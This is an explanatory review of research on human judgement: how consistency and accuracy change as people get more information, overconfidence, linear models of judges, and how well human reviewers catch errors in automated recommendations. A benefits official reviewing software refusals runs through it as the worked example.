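More cues could make someone less consistent because she reads them unreliably, combines them unreliably, or changes her approach from one occasion to the next.

Unreliable reading, which seems the most obvious cause, reduces consistency in longer files only if the official reads each item less carefully when there are more of them. That is quite likely when she has a fixed time for each file. A longer file offers more to misread, but misreadings of different cues partly cancel out. Suppose she averages a set of unrelated cues that vary equally, and misreads each one at random, with an error variance a quarter of the cue's variance. Her test–retest correlation will be 0.80 however many cues she has. If the cues instead have correlations of 0.6 with one another, it will rise from 0.80 with one cue to 0.96 with ten.

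Unreliable combination is a better explanation for Goldsberry's equal-weighting group. Those students had four clearly visible numbers and a simple rule, so they are unlikely to have misread much or to have been unsure of their policy. With too little time, they probably skipped steps or guessed.

The evidence for changes of approach is indirect. The CIA chapter describes research in which experts judged many cases and then explained how they had weighted the variables. Stock market analysts, for instance, predicted the long-term growth of 50 securities. Formulas fitted to the experts' judgements described their weighting more accurately than their own explanations did. The experts typically relied on a few major variables but believed they used many more. The psychologist R. N. Shepard suggested in 1964 that this may be because people remember having attended to every factor at some time,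 but fail to notice that they rarely consider more than one or two at once.

If someone considers only a few cues, and not the same ones each time, a longer list gives them more combinations to choose from. There are 10 ways to choose three cues from five and 9,880 ways to choose three from 40. The official might start with the payslips in March and the bank credits in April, and feel each time that she had looked at everything. Her standards could also change, as Slovic thought investors' standards did after gains and losses. If a tribunal overturned one of her refusals in the meantime, she might read the same statements more leniently.

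One way to separate these causes is to automate part of the judge's task. If she becomes consistent when a machine reads the cues accurately for her, the inconsistency came from how she read them. If she remains inconsistent, it comes from how she combines the cues or from a shifting approach. From 1991 to 1994, the US National Science Foundation funded a weather forecasting project that used this method. Its summary, NSF (1991), set out four studies, including one that automated the gathering and processing of information and others that examined each step as the amount of information grew.

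### When confidence outruns accuracy

Slovic's handicappers also estimated how likely they were to be right. Collins reports that with five variables they expected to pick 19 per cent of winners and picked 17 per cent, which is very good calibration (a close match between confidence and accuracy). They expected to pick 24 per cent with ten variables and more than 30 per cent with 40, but the share they picked did not change. All eight became more confident, while the changes in their accuracy were mixed, so the increase in confidence is the firmer result.

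Stuart Oskamp had found something similar in 1965. He divided a young man's case history into four parts and asked 32 people to answer the same 25 questions about the man's personality after reading each part. Eight were clinical psychologists and the rest were students, most of them graduate students in psychology. As the participants read more of the case history, their confidence rose strongly but their accuracy hardly changed. However, all 25 questions concerned one man, so the result depends heavily on whether the later parts of his case history contained useful clues to the answers.

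*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence increased more than accuracy as people received more information. In one study, people who knew college football well predicted the results of games between unnamed teams. They began with six statistics about each team and received six more at a time until they had 30. The psychologist Art Markman gives the averages in a post on The Health Care Blog, *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Accuracy rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, while confidence rose by 11, from 68 to 79 per cent. Markman treats accuracy as unchanged, but four more correct answers in every hundred would matter to an office that handles thousands of claims.

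Slovic, Oskamp, and Tsai and colleagues all asked the same people the same questions several times, adding information each time. Someone who has already picked a horse three times may feel surer the fourth time because the choice is familiar, whether or not they have new facts. An experiment that gives different amounts of information to different people avoids this problem.

Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, ran four experiments in which people predicted the results of professional basketball games. All participants saw statistics such as each team's win record and the half-time score, and half of them also saw the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident and less accurate. Fans who knew the names gave less weight to the statistics, partly because they favoured familiar teams against the odds. When they bet real money, they earned less than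 fans who did not know the names, but still believed the names had helped them.

In lens model terms, the most likely explanation is a fall in matching. A fan who recognises a famous team knows something about its quality, but the win record already includes most of that knowledge, so the fan counts it twice or lets it outweigh the score. This differs from overload, because a single name is easy to read. A benefits official could make the same mistake with one line in a file, such as the name of a street she thinks of as well-off.

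Details can distract people from better evidence even when people think of the details themselves. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, a doctoral dissertation on sports forecasting, reports that people who thought about details of a game before predicting the winner gave less weight to the most predictive information. The proposed reason is that the details, though of little use for picking a winner, were fresh in their memories.

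### Where the extra confidence comes from

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people are more confident with 30 statistics than with six because they know that 30 contain more information and because they overlook how little of the extra information they can use.

Another explanation is that people count evidence selectively. *Known Unknowns* (2015) sets out several theories of confidence, including support theory, in which people judge how likely something is from the balance of evidence for and against it. Overconfidence can arise when people think the evidence predicts the outcome better than it does. Markman adds that when evidence is plentiful and ambiguous, people are freer to pick the items that suit the answer they already prefer. If the official leans towards refusal, she will probably find something suspicious in ten more pages of bank statements, though the same pages might reassure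 her if she leaned towards approval.

*Reasons for Confidence* asked people to write down all the reasons for and against each of two possible answers to a general-knowledge question. The researchers expected confidence to depend more on the evidence for the chosen answer than on the evidence against it, and they expected a balanced list to reduce overconfidence. According to Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, techniques that make people consider alternatives have had modest success. These techniques narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making people less confident, without making them more accurate.

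People also make up their minds sooner than they expect to. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. Some participants received information piece by piece and stopped when they had decided. Others sampled the same material and predicted how many pieces they would need, and they predicted too many. A manager who asks officials how many documents they need to decide a claim may therefore get too high a number. Documents that an official reads after privately deciding might still make her feel more certain, though these studies did not test that.

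### A useful number that cost bettors money

People act on their confidence, and a study of American racetracks shows that this can lose them money even when the new information is good. In the early 1990s the *Daily Racing Form*, a newspaper for bettors, began printing the Beyer Speed Figure, which rates a horse's performance in a past race and allows comparisons between tracks. Karthik Balakrishnan, Darren Bernard and two colleagues examined the effect on betting in a study published in 2025. *Betting on Knowledge*, an account from the Foster School of Business at Bernard's university, reports that the figure helped to predict winners, but that people bet more after it appeared and so lost more.

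The losses follow from how the tracks take bets. All the money goes into a pool, the track keeps a fixed percentage, and the winners share the rest. If the track keeps 20 per cent and bettors stake $1 million, together they lose $200,000. If a new statistic leads them to stake $1.1 million, they lose $220,000, even if they now understand horses better. A bettor can profit from the speed figure only by using it better than the other bettors, who also have it.

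The researchers tested this explanation with trivia questions. They removed two wrong answers from each multiple-choice question, but paid only the participants who did better than average. Participants became more confident and bet more, although their results did not improve. At the tracks, the extra betting came mostly at weekends, when casual visitors attended, and it faded after about two years. Bernard thinks people cut back when they noticed how much they were losing.

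A reviewer of automated decisions may feel better placed to overrule the software after learning a useful fact, even if the software has already taken it into account, just as the speed figure made visitors feel better placed to bet. To correct herself as the bettors did, she would need to learn the results of her overrides, and a benefits office may never tell her.

### When more information helped

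In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, Peterson and Pitz (1986) asked people to predict quantities, and asked some of them to give a low and a high value, each with a 5 per cent chance that the true figure lay beyond it. The range should therefore contain the true figure nine times in ten. People's ranges were too narrow, as in earlier studies. Contrary to the usual pattern, this problem shrank when people had more information, because their predictions became more accurate and their ranges wider.

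People made more extreme predictions, and felt surer of them, when they had little information than when they had more. This may be because a single cue points in one direction, whereas several cues often conflict, and people can express that conflict by giving a range. The CIA chapter also notes that contradictory information can reduce an analyst's confidence.

Haran and colleagues obtained more varied results in three online studies. In the first, 183 people saw a jumble of objects, such as balls of four colours, for four seconds at a time. They could look as often as they liked before saying which type was most common, and looked 5.7 times on average. Those who looked more often were more accurate (r = 0.42) and more confident (r = 0.25), and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. Because people chose how often to look, some of this might reflect the kind of person who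 looks again rather than the effect of looking again. One trait, actively open-minded thinking, did predict how often people looked. It is a willingness to weigh evidence against a favoured belief and to spend enough time on a problem.

In the second study, Haran and colleagues randomly assigned 220 people to see the objects two, five or eight times, instead of letting them choose. Participants chose the most common type of object and gave a range that they were 80 per cent sure contained the total number of objects.

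| Views | Correct choices | Average confidence in choices | Ranges that contained the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.0% | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 63.7% | 41.3% |
| 8 | 71.0% | 70.1% | 36.8% |

Between two views and five, accuracy and confidence both rose. Between five and eight, accuracy stopped improving and confidence kept rising, just as it had among the handicappers. But these people had started out underconfident about their choices, so the last rise brought their confidence almost exactly into line with their accuracy. At the same time they remained badly overconfident about the total number of objects, since ranges that should have been right 80 per cent of the time were right about 40 per cent of the time. Researchers who had asked only about choices would have concluded that more information improved calibration, and researchers who had asked only for ranges would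 have found no benefit. (Open-minded thinking no longer predicted accuracy once everyone had a fixed number of views, which suggests that it had helped mainly by making people look more.)

### Features of the task that may explain the difference

The most important difference between these experiments is probably how useful the extra items were. Each new look at the balls was as informative as the last and reduced the error in the viewer's earlier impressions. Slovic's handicappers had chosen their best five variables first, so the other 35 were by their own account less useful, and many must have overlapped with the first five. Starting with the best cues builds diminishing returns into an experiment. Real files are often less well ordered, so a decisive payslip might not appear until page 14.

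Someone who looks again at the same balls also doesn't have to weigh one kind of fact against another. A handicapper has to decide how much a good jockey makes up for a heavy load, and then make the same trade-off in the next race. The fall in matching in Goldsberry's experiment suggests that much of the harm from extra cues arises in these trade-offs. If so, ten pages that confirm one figure should do less harm than ten pages about ten different subjects.

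The CIA chapter draws a similar distinction, based on what the new information is about. Analysts become more confident but little more accurate when they get further detail on factors they have already considered, or facts about other factors that have no real influence on the judgement. These two kinds make up most of what they read. More accurate values for the factors that matter most do help, as does a better understanding of which factors matter and how they fit together. For the benefits official, a second year of bank statements might only add detail, while the employer's payroll figure would correct a value that decides the claim. A note that the income threshold changed in April would improve her understanding of the rules. Goldsberry's weights were also information of this last kind, but they failed to help only because her students had no practical way to apply them or already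 knew enough to do without them.

The chapter adds that accurate data help most when people agree on how to interpret them. Its example is an assessment of whether an army division is ready for combat, which follows established procedures. Deciding a claim for help with rent under detailed rules is more like this than like predicting a horse race. The racing and football studies may therefore exaggerate the risk of giving an official a lot of information in rule-bound work. They may be a better guide where the official has to predict what somebody will do.

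It may also matter whether people look for information with a question in mind. In Haran and colleagues' first study, people who looked more often did better. They had one simple question to answer about the balls, and every look helped. But the CIA chapter reports research in which medical students who said they relied on collecting information thoroughly made less accurate diagnoses than average. The chapter suggests that forming hypotheses early makes the search more efficient. A patient's symptoms raise many possible questions, and a student without a hypothesis has no way to tell which tests would help.

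Haran and colleagues' third study shows how the same information can help in ordinary cases and harm in unusual ones. In the study, 200 people predicted ten American football games from a past season, with up to ten facts available about each game. People asked for about two facts per game, were right 56.5 per cent of the time and 71 per cent confident. In six of the games the team with the better record won, and people who had gathered more facts predicted those games better (r = 0.31). In the other four the weaker team won, and people who had gathered more facts did worse (r = −0.50), because most of the facts favoured the team that lost.

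Always backing the team with the better record would have predicted six games out of ten correctly, slightly more than the participants managed. That policy suits someone who has to predict every game, but a reviewer who checks automated refusals is looking for the claims in which the usual evidence is misleading. If a claimant lost a job in January and the software refused the claim because the tax record showed a high income, last year's payslips and bank credits will support the refusal too. Reading more of them may make the official surer that the software was right.

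## Reviews that pool many judgement studies

Slovic tested eight handicappers and Goldsberry tested 24 students. These samples are too small to show how consistent professionals usually are, or whether longer files generally make them less consistent. Reviews that combine many studies have a better chance of answering both questions, although the people and tasks they compare also differed in many other ways.

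### Professionals who judged the same case twice

Ashton (2000) gathered experiments in which professionals judged identical cases twice, and kept only those whose tasks resembled the professionals' everyday work. Most of the experiments came from medicine, psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management or business. Some repeated the cases within a single session, while others repeated the whole task a few days to several months later. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) reports Ashton's average test–retest correlations as 0.73 in medicine and 0.78 across all fields, and uses them in its own calculations.

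By the square-root rule, test–retest correlations of 0.73 and 0.78 cap accuracy at 0.85 and 0.88, which leaves room for very good judgement. But they still imply frequent reversals in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the benefits official scores each claim for how doubtful it seems, her scores follow a bell curve, and she refuses the more doubtful half. If she saw the same claims again, she would reverse her decision on 24 per cent of them with a correlation of 0.73, and on 22 per cent with 0.78. If she refused only the most doubtful tenth, she would reverse fewer decisions because fewer claims would lie close to her cut-off.

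The averages combine studies that repeat cases within one session with studies that repeat them after several months. People are more likely to remember a case within one session, which can overstate their consistency, and more likely to have learned something over several months, which can understate it. Ashton found that the averages differed between these designs as well as between fields, and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

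Correlations also give little information about how much individual judgements change. Mellers and colleagues report the size of the changes for general practitioners who judged five heart-failure cases twice. The doctor's two probability estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other in 62 per cent of the repeats, 11 to 20 points apart in 25 per cent, and more than 20 points apart in 13 per cent. Some doctors were much more consistent than others. Mellers and colleagues also cite a 2001 laboratory study by Dhami and Ayton, which found that magistrates made inconsistent bail decisions on repeated cases.

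In the best-known "noise audit" in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, underwriters at an insurance company priced the same cases independently. The spread in their prices therefore included lasting disagreements between underwriters as well as each underwriter's own random error.

### What Karelaia and Hogarth pooled

Many lens model studies have no repeated cases but do provide linear consistency (Rs), the indirect measure. Karelaia and Hogarth found usable figures in 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 task environments (combinations of a task and the conditions in which people did it) and almost 320,000 judgements. Accuracy averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, linear consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Half of the environments had a matching of 0.91 or more, so a minority with very poor matching pulled the average down.

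These figures come from a 2007 working paper. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 article covers 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions, though some averages changed slightly. For judges who had no chance to learn the task, average accuracy fell from 0.44 in the working paper to 0.41 in the article, and average linear consistency rose from 0.77 to 0.80.

Studies without feedback or practice are the better guide to most offices. In 186 of the working paper's environments, people practised over several blocks of cases, usually with some feedback, and their accuracy averaged 0.60. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann excluded every study with feedback or practice, arguing that managers and doctors often never learn whether they were right. Accuracy averaged 0.39 across the remaining 49 tasks. An earlier review by Kaufmann and Athanasou, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement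 as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (2009), found an average of 0.42 across 43 tasks.

Karelaia and Hogarth compared how much people improved with different types of feedback, after allowing for how well they started. People learned more when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that people learned more from seeing the outcomes or from a summary of how they had been weighting the cues. If that applies to benefits work, a list of the official's past mistakes may help her less than a note on which documents best predict a claimant's income.

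Practice also seemed to help most when the cues overlapped, as they do in real files. In environments with heavily overlapping cues, the product of matching and linear consistency was 0.46 without practice and 0.83 with it. When the cues were unrelated, practice made no difference. The comparison for overlapping cues covers only 25 environments, and different people took part in each.

### The number of cues

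Karelaia and Hogarth sorted the environments into three groups by number of cues:

| Cues | Environments | Accuracy | Matching (G) | Linear consistency (Rs) | Predictability (Re) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| More than 3 | 97 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Matching drops by about a fifth once there are more than three cues. Linear consistency stays where it was, whereas Slovic and Goldsberry both saw consistency fall as they added information. (The accuracy figures are less clear. The difference between two cues and more than three is statistically significant, but the difference between three and more than three is not.)

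Predictability hardly changes either, which limits the table's use as evidence about thicker files. The researchers chose different topics and set the difficulty themselves, so a ten-cue task in one study is not a three-cue task from another with seven useful cues added. The table therefore reflects the difficulty of weighing a longer list but not the benefit of better information. By the break-even condition, extra cues that lowered matching from 0.88 to 0.71 would have to raise predictability from 0.79 to 0.98 to leave accuracy unchanged. Few sets of documents could raise it that much, though offices would rarely add documents that contained no useful information.

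### Why the pooled figures differ from the experiments

Slovic and Goldsberry each tested the same people with few cues and with many, whereas the pooled data compare different people doing different work. Every field study had more than three cues, and judges in those studies were more consistent (0.84) than judges in laboratory studies with equally long lists (0.78). The field studies therefore raise the average only for long lists. In the laboratory studies alone, linear consistency falls from about 0.80 with two or three cues to 0.78 with more. This drop is in the expected direction but is less than half the size of Goldsberry's, from 0.94 to 0.89.

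Experience may have had a similar effect. Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their own rules more consistently than novices, after allowing for predictability and the part of the task that the linear formulas missed. If experts more often worked from long lists, their consistency would have offset some of the difficulty.

The coarse grouping explains why the pooled data cannot confirm or refute Slovic's result. His handicappers went from five variables to 40, and all of those conditions belong in the group with more than three. Grouping is a poor explanation for the conflict with Goldsberry, because her students' consistency fell between three cues and four, exactly where Karelaia and Hogarth drew the line. Linear consistency had a standard deviation of 0.14 across the environments, so a comparison of 90 with 97 of them has a standard error of about 0.02. A general fall of 0.05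 would probably have been visible. (Such calculations treat the environments as a random sample, which Karelaia and Hogarth say they are not.)

Linear consistency may also be too indirect a measure, partly because formulas with many cues can fit a small set of judgements too closely. In a study by Cooper and Werner, nine psychologists and nine case managers used 17 cues to predict which of 33 prison inmates would become violent. An uncorrected formula with 17 cues would reach an Rs of about 0.7 even if the 33 ratings were random. The problem is much smaller when each person makes more judgements. People in the environments with more than three cues made 111 judgements each on average. With ten cues, that number of judgements would inflate an Rs of 0.79 only to about 0.81.

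Rs can also stay the same while random error grows. The official's linear rule accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in her estimates, stable nonlinear habits for 17 per cent and random error for 19 per cent. With a longer file, she might abandon habits such as ignoring small bank credits, and make more slips. If the stable nonlinear share fell to 6 per cent and random error rose to 30 per cent, Rs would still be 0.80, but her test–retest correlation would fall from 0.81 to 0.70. This could have happened in some of the pooled studies, but it did not happen in Goldsberry's, where Rs and the test–retest correlation fell together.

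The pooled result holds despite these explanations. Longer lists probably do reduce consistency in some conditions, perhaps when the list is very long or time is short, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule. The evidence on weighting is stronger, because matching fell both in the pooled data and among Goldsberry's students. An office that adds documents to its files therefore has more reason to worry that officials will give the wrong ones too much weight than that they will become inconsistent.

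Linear consistency was lower in tasks where each cue deserved more weight than all the less important cues combined, averaging 0.74 compared with 0.82 in other tasks. A benefits claim can be such a task if the employer's payroll figure should outweigh everything else in the file. Across 45 field environments, judges were more consistent where the cues predicted the outcome better (r = 0.52), as Brehmer had claimed from a smaller sample, but there was no such relationship in the laboratory. The field result comes from comparing different tasks, so it does not show whether adding a good cue to an existing task would make judges more consistent.

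### Judges who had to find their own cues

In most of the pooled studies, the researchers gave people the value of every cue. In 40 environments the judges had to work out the values, and often which cues to look for. The benefits official does this when she reads through bank statements, and doesn't need to when software extracts the monthly income for her. Among tasks with more than three cues, the two groups compare as follows:

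| | Environments | Accuracy | Matching (G) | Linear consistency (Rs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges found the cues | 27 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Researchers supplied the cues | 67 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The judges who found their own cues were less consistent but much more accurate. Better matching cannot explain most of the gain in accuracy, because the product of matching and linear consistency was only slightly higher for these judges, at 0.60 compared with 0.56. Much of the rest probably came from information that the analysts had not coded, such as useful details that someone may notice in the original documents but that are missing from a summary sheet. C, the correlation between what the two formulas missed, averaged 0.13 across all the environments where judges found the cues and 0.03 where researchers supplied them.

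This also casts doubt on whether the lower Rs means that people judged less consistently, because Rs falls even when people rely steadily on information that was not coded. Some of the fall from 0.83 to 0.75 may be random error, since people have more chances to make mistakes when they read cues from raw material, but measuring how much would require people to judge the same cases more than once.

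Judges were not randomly assigned to find their own cues or receive them, so those who found their own may have worked in fields that suited them. They may also have had more practice, since across tasks of all sizes they made an average of 263 judgements each, compared with 55 for the others. The figures are still a reason for caution about replacing documents with a summary. An office that looked only at consistency would conclude that the summary had improved its officials' work, even though their accuracy might have fallen.

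### Why a model of the judge usually beats the judge

If random error lowers accuracy, one way to remove it is to replace the judge with a linear formula fitted to that person's past judgements. The formula is called a model of the judge, and psychologists call the method bootstrapping. Lewis Goldberg made the case for it in 1970 with clinical judgements, and Robyn Dawes studied it in graduate admissions in 1971.

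A formula that copies a judge can be more accurate than the judge, even though it contains only part of what the judge knew. This is because the formula gives a payslip the same weight on every file, while the weight the official gives it varies slightly from day to day. Because the formula's linear consistency is 1, its accuracy is G·Re. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data this averages 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. The formula was more accurate on average in every category of task and judge that they examined.

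Camerer, in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), concluded that the method would improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. An office could therefore use it when it doesn't know the right answers, which is when the method is most useful. The benefits manager needs only the official's past estimates and the cues in her files to build the model.

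If the true outcomes are available, it is better to fit the formula to them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a linear model "proper" if its weights give the best prediction of the outcome. Such models outperform intuitive judgement when the outcome and the cues are all numbers. In the pooled studies, the outcome formula had an average correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, although it would do somewhat worse on new cases than on those used to fit it. The gap between 0.79 and 0.64 is due to the judges' poor weighting, which a model of the judge reproduces.

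### When the judge does as well

A model of the official would lose what she learns by phone and any sound exceptions she makes to her usual rule. By the lens equation, this loss outweighs the gain in consistency when

C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²) > G·Re·(1−Rs)

which rearranges to

C > [G·Re/√(1−Re²)]·√[(1−Rs)/(1+Rs)]

With Karelaia and Hogarth's overall averages, C would have to exceed 0.35 for judges to outperform their models, but it averaged only 0.05. The threshold is 0.39 for novices, whose C averaged 0.03, and about 0.23 for experts, whose C averaged 0.17. This fits Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that the models outperformed novices by an average of 0.11 and experts by only 0.01. With an average lead that small, some experts must have done about as well as their models or better.

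When Karelaia and Hogarth considered the features together, the judge's own consistency (Rs) best predicted the size of the model's lead. If one group of judges had an Rs 0.10 lower than another, the model's lead was about 0.06 larger. The lead was smaller when judges had to find the cues, had more expertise or had a chance to learn. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a test on new cases can properly establish how well such a model works.

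Reviews disagree about whether the judge's expertise matters. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found no clear evidence that the model's success depended on expertise or on the field. The model did better when the outcome was objective than when it was a test score or someone's opinion. This could matter for an office that treats a senior colleague's ruling as the right answer, because a model of the official leaves out any uncoded considerations that she and her colleague share, whether or not those considerations are correct.

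### Correcting for measurement error

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann argued that earlier reviews had underestimated the model by ignoring measurement error. If a doctor's test–retest correlation is 0.73, dividing the doctor's accuracy by the square root of that correlation, about 0.85, estimates what the accuracy would have been without random error. They made similar corrections for unreliable outcomes, such as another doctor's opinion, but not for objective ones. Where they had no test–retest figure for a field, they assumed 0.90.

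| Field | Judge | Model of the judge | Judge, corrected | Model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Business | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Education | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Psychology | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Other | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| All fields | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

(The model's figures for psychology and for all fields leave out five tasks.)

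Kaufmann and colleagues report that the correction raises the model's lead from 0.07 to 0.23. But 0.23 is the difference between the corrected model and the uncorrected judge. Correcting both gives a lead of 0.17. Even that may be too high, because the correction also raises matching. Matching compares two fitted formulas, and fitting a formula to many judgements already averages out much of their random error, so dividing by 0.85 probably corrects for much of that error twice.

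The uncorrected comparison is more practical for an office deciding whether to use such a model, because its officials make random errors and the corrected figure describes an official who doesn't. The 0.07 is close to Karelaia and Hogarth's 0.09, even though Kaufmann and colleagues excluded all studies with practice or feedback. The correction is more useful where outcomes are poorly recorded, since both the judge and the model may then be more accurate than they appear.

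Business is the only field where the judges kept a small lead, with or without the correction. It includes bank loan officers, whose judgement psychologists had already debated. In 1976 Robert Libby published evidence on bankruptcy prediction that conflicted with Goldberg's, and Goldberg replied that year by questioning how much it conflicted. The business figures cover only nine tasks, so a lead of 0.03 is weak evidence that managers and loan officers know something that their models leave out.

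Removing random error helps most where people already know which cues matter, so the limits of consistency are clearer in the psychology studies, which included predictions of violence. The judges' linear consistency averaged 0.79, about the same as in the other fields, but their matching was only 0.38. They applied poor weights fairly steadily, so even a model that applied the same weights perfectly could reach only 0.26.

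## Experiments in which people check automated recommendations

The judges in the pooled studies saw only the cues. A reviewer also sees the system's output and must decide whether it is wrong, which takes a different skill. The benefits official might be poor at estimating incomes but good at noticing that the software has counted the same wage twice. Experiments on reviewers measure how often they catch such errors and how often they change correct outputs.

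### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing review with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from response bias. An override rate combines the two. Sensitivity is how well an official can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives. Suppose every file gives her some impression of how doubtful the software's decision is, and she overrides the decision when her doubt passes a threshold. Wrong decisions look more doubtful on average, but some look fine and some correct ones look doubtful.

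Both can be calculated from the hit rate, h, and the false-alarm rate, f. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then, in the notation that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses for people who check AI-assisted work, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

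c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

A d′ of zero means that the reviewer overrides correct outputs as often as wrong ones. A higher c means more reluctance to override. In the invented example below, two officials each review 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and both have a sensitivity of 1.5:

| | Readier official | More reluctant official |
|---|---|---|
| Response bias (c) | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Hit rate | 69% | 31% |
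| False-alarm rate | 16% | 2% |
| Total overrides | 212 | 51 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 69 | 31 |
| Correct refusals spoiled | 143 | 20 |
| Change in accuracy | −7.4 points | +1.0 point |

The official who is readier to override does so four times as often as her colleague, but the two are equally good at recognising errors. By the override formula, her review does harm and her colleague's does a little good. Accuracy is highest at a threshold of about c = 1.46, where an official would correct 24 wrongful refusals and overturn 12 correct ones. Unless sensitivity improves, review of these files therefore cannot add more than 1.2 points to accuracy. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the best threshold is much lower, and an official using it would correct 51 wrongful refusals and overturn 62 correct ones.

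Some of what looks like an inability to spot errors may be the result of an inconsistent threshold. An official who used the lower threshold in March and the higher one in April would have a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent over the two months. Her sensitivity would appear to be 1.34, although it was 1.5 in each month.

An experiment can measure sensitivity only if it includes correct outputs as well as wrong ones. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out, a test that scores only hits favors people who flag more outputs, even if they can't tell which are wrong. Estimates are also rough when a test contains few errors. If an official catches all three errors in a test, z(h) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one case, which makes her hit rate 3.5 out of 4.

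### People who could adjust a forecast

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people improve recommendations when allowed to change them. The 292 participants, mostly students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. For each of 20 pupils, they saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject. They also chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles.

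Participants were randomly assigned either to submit the estimate they received unchanged (108 people) or to have the option of adjusting it first (184 people). Being able to adjust the estimate made participants more likely to choose the model (73 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent). Those who could adjust it also reported more confidence in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, against 41).

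Their predictions were slightly worse, however. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with adjustment and 17.4 without. This small difference (p = 0.04) is not strong evidence that adjustment did harm, but it is better evidence that adjustment brought no benefit, since participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates.

Participants were also no better than chance at choosing which estimates to change. Sele and Chugunova counted an estimate as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the pupil's real result, and the worst quarter of estimates met that threshold. Participants adjusted 60 per cent of these and 64 per cent of the others. The average adjustment was 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the smaller ones. Treating the two shares as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a sensitivity of about −0.1, where 0 is chance.

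Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". But the participants had the same nine facts as the model. Large errors would mostly occur for pupils who did much better or worse than others with similar profiles, and nothing on the screen would identify those pupils. The official who learns by phone that a job ended in January is better able to catch an error, because the model lacks that fact. The experiment tested reviewers who had authority but no private information, and it did not test experts.

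### Combinations of people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. This yielded 370 comparisons, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

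The combinations of people and software did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If scores followed a bell curve, a g of −0.23 would put the average combination at the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores. The second comparison is demanding, because an office does not always know beforehand whether its staff or its software will do better, but it is the right one for an office that could let the software decide alone.

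The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). The estimate for tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Reviewing benefit refusals is a choice between fixed options, so if the software is also better than the staff, the office is in the less favourable group in both comparisons.

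Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

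Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined what people do when they disagree with an AI. They analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. Out of every 1,000 cases, people's own answer conflicted with correct advice in about 210 and with wrong advice in about 130. People adopted the correct advice 34 per cent of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80 per cent of the time. These rates imply that they reached the right answer in about 175 of the 340 disagreements. They would have been right in 130 if they had ignored the AI, and in 210 if they had always followed it.

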